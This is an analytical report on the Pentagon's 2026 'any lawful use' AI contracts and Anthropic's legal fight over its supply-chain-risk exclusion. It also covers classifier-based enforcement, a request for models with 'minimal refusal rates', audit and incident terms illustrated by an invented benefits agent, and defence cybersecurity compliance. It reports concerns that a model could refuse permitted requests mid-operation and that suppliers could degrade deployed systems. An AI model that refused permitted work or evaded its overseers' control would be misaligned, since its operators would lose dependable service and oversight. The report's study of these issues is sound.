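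On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its secret and top-secret networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement did not include the contract terms, but Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI, xAI and Google.

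The Pentagon has a separate platform, GenAI.mil, for less sensitive work. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used it by May. On 31 August the department announced that it would add Grok and ChatGPT to the platform, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

A supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" term can still decline particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal kept Google's engineers off the project, but it would not necessarily stop the military from using Gemini for similar work under the April terms.

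### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that AI companies lack the authority to decide how the military uses their products. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and commanders answer for what they do under it. An AI company's chief executive has no such mandate and can change the company's policy overnight. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, the administration accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

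Some people who distrust the military's use of AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf finds it worrying that companies get to make decisions in warfare, including those about safeguards, "that are ultimately state obligations". The CSIS paper calls for the government to own its drone-command software, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions".

The department also worries that a model could refuse a request during an operation. If a ship's crew relies on a model to tell incoming missiles from friendly aircraft, people could die if it refuses, and the crew would have no time to call the supplier. NSPM-11 therefore requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may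 grant exceptions for up to a year.

Relying on a single supplier makes a refusal more dangerous. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said after the dispute with Anthropic that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Uniform terms also make it easier to use several suppliers. Without them, an officer choosing among models would have to know which uses each company forbids, and a plan that one company's policy allows might break another's.

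### The suppliers' case

Defenders of contractual limits reply that "lawful" is a poor standard when the law lags behind technology. Congress never voted to let the government track a million people through a prayer app. The practice grew in a gap in the law, and AI has made it far more powerful. The government's lawyers may also interpret the law badly and in secret. After the September 2001 attacks, Justice Department lawyers approved dragnet surveillance and torture in memos that the department later withdrew.

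Developers also know how their products fail. A model that invents a court case in a legal brief could also invent a reason to strike a building, and its developer may be the first to see that it isn't ready for that use. The guest authors add that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters. A weapon that carries out every order removes that check on a government. They accept that some autonomous weapons, such as missile defences on ships, are already appropriate and that more will probably follow.

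A supplier that refuses to sell for certain uses also leaves the government free to buy from a competitor or build its own system.

OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to the "all lawful purposes" wording. It says the military needs strong models and that AI companies should work closely with democratic institutions. It relies on technical controls to prevent its product from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and argues that these controls protect the public better than a usage policy alone. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune notes that Google can also argue that refusing the term could bring serious legal and business risks.

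The Pentagon has good reason to object to a remote off switch, but it doesn't need an "any lawful use" term to prevent one. A contract could forbid the supplier to interrupt the service and still exclude two or three uses. Planners would know those limits in advance and could choose another system. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. In its analysis, the rule against disabling a system covers only who controls it.

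The weakest point in the suppliers' case is that they claim the right to judge military uses of their tools but often don't know what those uses are. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### Enforcement by technical means

OpenAI says it can check for itself that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. To do this, it runs the models only in the cloud, screens their use with classifiers, and places staff with security clearances alongside the military's users.

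**Cloud-only deployment** means the models run on servers, not on a drone or missile. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The guest authors disagree, because a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link just as a remote pilot does. Jamming can cut that link, which is a large part of why armies want software on the drone itself. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out only weapons that have to work without a connection.

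**Classifiers** are programs that check requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. OpenAI says it can run and update them itself. A classifier could easily catch a request to track a named American politician, but it would have more trouble with a request for the movements of device 48213, because nothing in the request shows whether the owner is American. A stricter classifier would also block lawful work abroad.

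**Cleared staff.** The February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. They may see uses that no classifier flags. But the military wants them there to make the system work, and secrecy rules limit what they can tell others. The expert the guest authors consulted was very sceptical that the department would give the engineers a meaningful role in sensitive operations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

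These tools could block a forbidden use before it happens, but their legal basis is uncertain. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems, yet the contract allows all lawful purposes. The published terms do not settle whether the department can make OpenAI allow a lawful request that a classifier has blocked. A section of the February amendment headed "System Oversight" may answer this, but the government blacked out the whole section. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, although The Intercept is still waiting for the documents that cover classified networks.

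NSPM-11 makes OpenAI's position harder. The memorandum opposes companies being able to degrade a system, or to "materially modify" it without the government's approval. An update that makes a classifier block more requests might count as either. The memorandum directs officials and does not change OpenAI's contract, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects its policies to become contract requirements.

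### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer technical limits from OpenAI even before the February deal. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, labelled P00003, in which OpenAI's deliverables included "Mission Models" for national security work. The document defined these models as having "minimal refusal rates".

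A model has to refuse fewer requests if it is to do military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and a military analyst may need to ask about explosives or poison gas regularly. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. It might also have meant a model that rarely refuses but runs behind a separate classifier. The public part of the document does not list the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

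OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson says the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, has reasons to doubt this account. It had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Another document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on 6 February to an expanded version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the text was not the final version.

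The two clear denials are some evidence, and a government office could easily release the wrong file. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the correct version, and the lawyer had no definite date for releasing it. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

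## What happened when a supplier refused the Pentagon's term

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term on 26 February 2026. Within a week, the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and had formally excluded it from defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled that most of the government's measures were unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

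### From ultimatum to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

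Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

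At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Heavier users, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

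The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." They did not reach agreement, and later that week the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

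Civilian agencies had already started cancelling work with Anthropic. One instruction at the State Department was "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]". More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

### Two statutes and two courts

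Hegseth had relied on two laws with similar purposes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Point | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the defence department | A 2018 law for federal agencies generally |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
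| What the exclusion covers | National security systems | The agency's information technology, including work by subcontractors |
| Alternatives | The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Who gets notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, in advance unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

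There were two lawsuits because the two statutes have different rules on which court hears a challenge, as the last row shows. Congress required suppliers to challenge action under § 4713 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and barred other courts from reviewing it. Congress made no such rule for § 3252, so Anthropic could challenge that designation before a trial judge, together with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

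### Judge Lin's ruling in California

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, the ban on commercial dealings and the § 3252 designation. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the relief permanent.

Lin's first ground was retaliation for speech. A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin relied on the government's own statements to find that motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

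The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a supplier that refused quietly. Lin held that it had not proved this. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and in that time the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

The government also asked Lin to apply the more lenient test that governs its actions as an employer or customer. She refused, because a customer does not normally order other companies to stop trading with a supplier. She added that the measures would fail the lenient test too.

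One step in her reasoning is less convincing. The department had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the measures. But the department could reply that it began to distrust Anthropic because the company refused the term.

Lin's second ground was due process. The measures damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, so the government owed it notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless there was an emergency, and Lin saw none. She also thought a hearing would have exposed a basic error in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to Anthropic's uncontested evidence, once the department has deployed a model, the company cannot access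 it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic can only supply a new model, which the department tests before use.

The third ground was administrative law, which requires agencies to stay within their powers, follow their own procedures and give genuine reasons. Lin found several failures:

- The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic.
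- The § 3252 definition covers covert acts by an adversary. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms.
- The department produced no discussion of less intrusive measures, either for its own file or for Congress.
- Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- The reasons looked like a pretext. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off, then dropped that claim and said the company might "poison" a future model.

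She also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials had since discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

Anthropic lost part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action.

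### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

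Two of the three upheld the exclusion on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument on the statute has five steps:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works.
2. To manipulate something is to operate or control it, whatever the motive.
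3. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
4. Those restrictions have blocked tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute arose over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way.
5. The department therefore had "ample support" for concluding that Claude might not perform as needed, which is a risk the statute covers.

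The third step makes much of Lin's technical evidence irrelevant, because a remote switch does not matter if the refusals are already in the model when the department receives it. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and more generally to follow a written set of principles. That training could cause Claude to refuse a request during an operation, as the department fears.

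The evidence for the fourth step looks weaker in Lin's account. The blocked tasks she describes were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two contractual limits there.

The dispute over the operation started when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with one of the department's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was about ethics, law or the model's reliability. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

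Michael was also concerned because, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission. Lin interpreted the statement only as an offer to allow exceptions.

Courts usually defer to the executive on military risks, and the majority asked whether the department had enough support for its judgement. A few refusals and one unresolved question about an operation might meet that standard. Katsas accepted that an unconstrained model might also select the wrong targets, but he held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

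The majority also rejected the due process claim. It concluded that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The statute allows notice after an exclusion when the national security need is urgent. Anthropic had argued that it was implausible for the department to fear Claude so much while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

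### Refusing a term and criticising the government

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents Katsas's First Amendment reasoning at length. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he disagreed with Lin about the cause of the exclusion.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department signed an agreement with it in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei refused the term. Hegseth's post was full of insults, but he also used it to demand access to Claude "for every lawful purpose" and to complain of a "veto power". Katsas saw this as a contract dispute, and in his view the First Amendment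 did not oblige the department to continue a relationship it considered a security risk.

The majority held that the government may exclude a supplier for refusing a term it considers essential, even if the supplier has also explained the refusal in public. It did not hold that a company loses its freedom of speech when it bids for defence work.

The order of events cannot fully separate the two motives, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and a public criticism. Michael's memo also supports both. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it claimed an approval role, and further when it took the dispute to the press. Because the evidence is so mixed, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the criticism, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove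 that the criticism caused the exclusion.

The two courts also considered different measures. A contract term more plausibly explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems than why it ordered defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not address the constitutional claims. The extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) show that the disagreement was over the words "or otherwise manipulate".

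Henderson accepted that "manipulate" can have the majority's meaning, as when a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. But the word can also mean interfering by deceptive means, as when someone manipulates an election. Judges choose between such meanings by reading the whole sentence, and here "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Henderson thought the list "decidedly" favours the narrower meaning, which requires an intentionally subversive act.

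She also stressed that Congress had carefully defined the risk because the power was so sweeping. The secretary may use the power only after finding a "significant" risk that fits the definition. Congress passed the law in response to calls from the intelligence services, and she did not believe lawmakers had a case like Anthropic's in mind.

The 2018 wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the 2010 law, § 3252, had "an adversary", and applied "maliciously" only to the introduction of unwanted functions. That suggests the 2018 law reaches further. But the manipulation must be done "so as to" surveil, deny or disrupt, which seems to describe someone with a harmful purpose.

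Henderson's reading also avoids an awkward result. If controlling a product's functions is enough, every developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests is manipulating the design so as to manipulate the function. A company that limits its software to 50 users, as the licence provides, arguably does the same. The significant-risk requirement would exclude trivial cases, but the department decides whether a risk is significant, and courts review that decision with deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

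### Outside arguments

Almost all the friend-of-the-court briefs in Washington supported Anthropic. They came from 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities.

Trade associations made the main commercial argument in California. Their members had built Claude into products for the government and suddenly faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, with no clear guidance on what they had to remove. They feared that the government could take the same measures against them without findings or a hearing. In a separate brief, 38 people working at AI companies argued that the measures would discourage experts from discussing how their own technology might fail.

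The only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's argument that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The majority's holding was close to this. The argument gives the military a sound reason to avoid depending on such a vendor, but it does not settle whether Congress meant to treat the vendor like a saboteur.

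### What the government may now do to a supplier that keeps its limits

Both courts accept that the Pentagon does not have to buy a product whose limits it dislikes. Lin's injunction expressly let the Pentagon switch to other AI suppliers. The courts' rulings differ on measures that reach beyond the Pentagon's own purchases.

| Government action | Effect on the supplier | Position after both rulings |
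|---|---|---|
| Decline to buy, or end a contract | It loses that customer | Allowed, if the reason is lawful |
| Exclude the product from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them | It also loses business with defence contractors | Allowed under § 4713; Lin struck down the parallel § 3252 designation |
| Order every federal agency to stop using it | It loses the civilian agencies as well | Lin barred agencies from carrying out the order against Anthropic |
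| Forbid defence contractors to deal with it at all | It may lose private business unrelated to government | Unlawful, as the government concedes |

Suppose a company repairs Air Force jets and also runs a hotel booking site. If the Air Force stops buying Claude, the company can still use it in both businesses. Under the § 4713 exclusion, the company must keep Claude out of the repair system it runs for the Air Force but can still use it on the booking site. Under Hegseth's February order, it would have had to drop Claude from both or lose the Air Force as a customer.

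The boundary is less clear for tools that contractors use in their own work. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department gave assurances in California that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately. Those assurances do not cover § 4713.

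Many contractors may not want to run one AI system for defence work and another for everything else. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If contractors do stop, a lawful exclusion could have some of the same effect as the unlawful boycott, without an order from the Pentagon.

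The two rulings on the statutes are compatible. A company that openly refuses a term may not be an "adversary" that would "subvert" a system under one statute, but its refusal may still leave a risk that "any person" would "manipulate" a product under the other. The rulings on speech and due process are harder to reconcile, and neither court has to follow the other. For now, Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, much as MeriTalk described in April when the first orders came out.

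That protection for civilian work is weaker than it looks. Other agency heads can also use Section 4713, so a civilian department could try to rely on the D.C. Circuit's reading to exclude a supplier from its own systems. The department would have to make its own written findings, and a social media post would not be enough, but it would not have to show that the supplier meant any harm.

A supplier that wants to keep a limit is probably safer putting it only in the contract, because the majority relied heavily on restrictions built into Claude. If a model had no relevant refusals, its supplier could argue that a customer's written promise does not manipulate anything. But the supplier would then have to trust the customer to keep the promise.

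The Constitution limits even an ordinary decision to stop buying. Lin held that ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. She had put the question to the government's lawyer, who would not answer yes or no.

### Rehearing, appeal and talks

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that the secretary skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Lin's.

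The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. A decision to rehear the case would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the court also suspended it.

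In California, the government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would have to overturn that judgment to revive the wider ban. Lin refused to suspend the judgment even for a week, because the government had followed her earlier order for five months without showing any harm.

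The two sides have also kept talking outside court. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss Mythos, and around that time the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy it. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing.

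## How audit and incident-reporting terms work in practice

Audit and incident-reporting terms deal with unintended system failures, a more ordinary problem than the dispute with Anthropic over uses it wanted to forbid. The main sets of terms would treat the same failure very differently, as an invented case shows.

### Four hundred wrongly closed claims

A benefits office uses an AI agent that decides 1,000 claims a day, including weekends. After an update to the underlying model, the agent starts misreading one type of medical certificate and wrongly closes 40 claims a day. The supplier notices at the end of day three, after 120 claims have been wrongly closed. The agent keeps running until the end of day ten, when the total reaches 400.

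The table assumes that the office signed each set of terms with its standard options and left any blanks empty. In the Pentagon's case, the office pays benefits to military families, and the terms are the parts of the contract that OpenAI has published.

| Terms | Must the supplier report it? | To whom, and by when | Who may inspect what | Remedy | Do claimants learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
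| EU, high-risk version | Only if it has reason to think the system breaches the clauses | The buyer, with no deadline | The buyer: documents, staff, premises and the logs needed to check compliance | Immediate correction; default if the supplier misses the deadline in an audit report | Not from the supplier, though the buyer may publish audit conclusions |
| GSA, final version | Yes, if the update made performance materially worse or the supplier materially violated the clause | The government: seven days for the update, 72 hours for a violation | The government: the model, using its own automated tests | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order | No duty to tell them |
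| UK, large services contract | No duty specific to AI errors | Not applicable | The buyer: legal compliance and, with the technology schedule, design and test records | Repair within three working days, where practicable, if the software fails its specification | Not through the contract |
| Australia, off-the-shelf version | Yes | The buyer, immediately | The buyer: logs at any time; premises and records after reasonable notice | The supplier must stop the agent; damages up to three times the price, or unlimited for a breach of statute | No duty to tell them |
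| Pentagon, OpenAI's published terms | No published duty | Not applicable | No published audit right | None published | No published duty |

The time limits greatly affect how many people lose their benefits. If the supplier obeys the Australian terms, it stops the agent on day three, after about 120 people have lost theirs. Under GSA's 72-hour limit, the notice could arrive at the end of day six, after 240 closures. Under GSA's seven-day limit, the supplier could report the harmful update on time at the end of day ten, after the agent had closed all 400 claims.

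Under the GSA clause, the time limit depends on how the supplier classifies the failure. Will reports that the clause requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy, so wrong closures are not clearly a violation. A supplier that tested the update carefully could claim compliance and take the full week. One that skipped the tests would have only 72 hours, but it would have to report its own breach.

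GSA's drafts had another 72-hour duty, for security incidents. A chatbot's bad advice would not normally count as one, but Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026) discusses a statutory definition that includes threats to the integrity of information. An agent that closes a claim alters the office's own records, so the office could argue that the agent had damaged the integrity of those records. If the final clause keeps this duty, that argument would give the office a firmer deadline.

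The office would also need to know why the agent closed each claim. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the outputs that the clause covers no longer include "technical system-level generated information". A supplier could argue that this exclusion applies to the log of the agent's steps. The office would then own the 400 closure decisions but might have to negotiate for the records that explain them.

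**EU.** If the agent makes no other mistakes, it is 96% accurate, and because the accuracy annex is empty, the supplier can argue that it has nothing to report. The office could reply that the update was a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment and allow an extra audit. But under the European Commission text, whether the update counts as a substantial modification also depends on compliance, so the two sides would have the same dispute again.

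Even if the office wins, its damages depend on the main contract. Sanchez-Graells complains that the official commentary does little to explain how to fit the clauses into that contract. An office with the older light version might have fewer terms to rely on. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells warned that the light version, as it stood in 2023, had no default terms on corrective action or audit.

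**UK.** The office's best argument is that the update itself would be a breach, even before the agent closed any claims, if the supplier didn't give the three months' notice that the housing ministry's version requires. That argument would fail if a hosted model falls outside the contract's definition of software. The legal duty to report personal data breaches probably wouldn't apply, because nobody had broken through the system's security. The supplier could repair the agent on day six without telling the office about the 240 people the agent had already cut off.

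Under Australia's clauses, the supplier may use only a model that the buyer has named or approved, so an unapproved update would also be a breach here. The agent approves claims as well as closing them, so if the duty to stop it applies and the office has no staff to take over, hundreds of other people will wait longer for their money. Before signing, the office should work out who would handle 1,000 claims a day.

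OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon mostly restrict what the department may do with the system. If the department's policy required a person to approve each closure, letting the agent decide alone might put the department, not OpenAI, in breach of the term on high-stakes decisions. The unpublished parts of the contract may deal with errors and repairs.

None of these terms requires anyone to tell the claimants that a software fault closed their claims. The office would normally send them a letter saying they can challenge the decision. In Britain, a claimant usually has one month to ask for a benefit decision to be reconsidered. If the office took five weeks to trace the affected cases, some people would have missed that deadline and would need permission to make a late request. A buyer could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to list every affected case within two days, but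 the office would still have to reopen the claims.

### The defence cybersecurity clause

AI clauses are too new to have much of a record, but the Pentagon has used a similar cybersecurity clause for years. The clause, 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's addition to the main federal purchasing rules, applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. It largely took its present form in 2015.

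The contractor must meet a federal security standard with 110 requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. The deadline was the end of 2017. The contractor must also report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department access for forensic analysis if asked. Subcontractors that handle the same information have the same duties. GSA's March draft used the same two time limits (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026).

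At first, contractors in effect declared their own compliance by signing the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported finding weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities on contractors' networks. Contracting offices had no process for checking compliance and did not always know which contractors held the sensitive information. The inspector general later reported that five audits between 2018 and 2023 had consistently found officials failing to verify compliance.

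Since late 2020, contractors have had to give the department a score, which they usually calculate themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most missing requirements, down to a minimum of −203.

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that allegedly misstated their security. Five settlements involving defence contracts show the range:

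| Contractor | Settlement | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance to win defence and NASA contracts |
| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | It failed to meet security requirements on 15 defence and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a false score and left it uncorrected |
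| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | A cybersecurity laboratory had no antivirus software, and the reported score was false |

A self-declared score can be very misleading. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena.

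Insiders started all five cases by suing as whistleblowers. They had seen the systems from within, and the contracting officers had not. The Act rewards whistleblowers with a share of the money, but it can't deal with failures that no employee notices or is willing to report. It is also slow. Aerojet's settlement concerned conduct from almost a decade earlier. The payments went to the government and the whistleblower, not to anyone whose data was at risk.

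The five settlements total about $24 million and are only some of the cases. Most contractors may well be honest, but a company deciding in 2018 whether to spend heavily on security had little reason to expect anyone to check.

### Outside certification, and its suspension

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, since suspended, would have required contractors with sensitive information to have an outside assessor check the 110 requirements from 10 November 2026. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the department expected this to affect about 80,000 of the 220,000 to 300,000 companies in the defence supply chain.

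On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC and ordered a 60-day review of the whole programme. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* adds that the later phases stopped too. Michael Duffey, the department's acquisition chief, said in the announcement that the decision would keep a strict security baseline "while removing paralyzing costs".

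SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also acknowledged in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* that there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

In an October 2025 report by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared for the outside assessments. That supports the department's decision to delay, because a strict deadline might have left it without suppliers. But the assessors were going to check requirements that contractors had been promising to meet since 2017, so some of the cost blamed on certification was probably the cost of meeting those requirements. An unprepared company isn't necessarily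 insecure, though, since some of the preparation is paperwork.

Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the department told officials to remove the outside certification requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts. The original clause remains in force, including its 72-hour rule. For now, the department has largely returned to the system its auditors had criticised, relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections, backed by the False Claims Act. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme outlined some short- and medium-term steps in late October.

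### What carries over to AI

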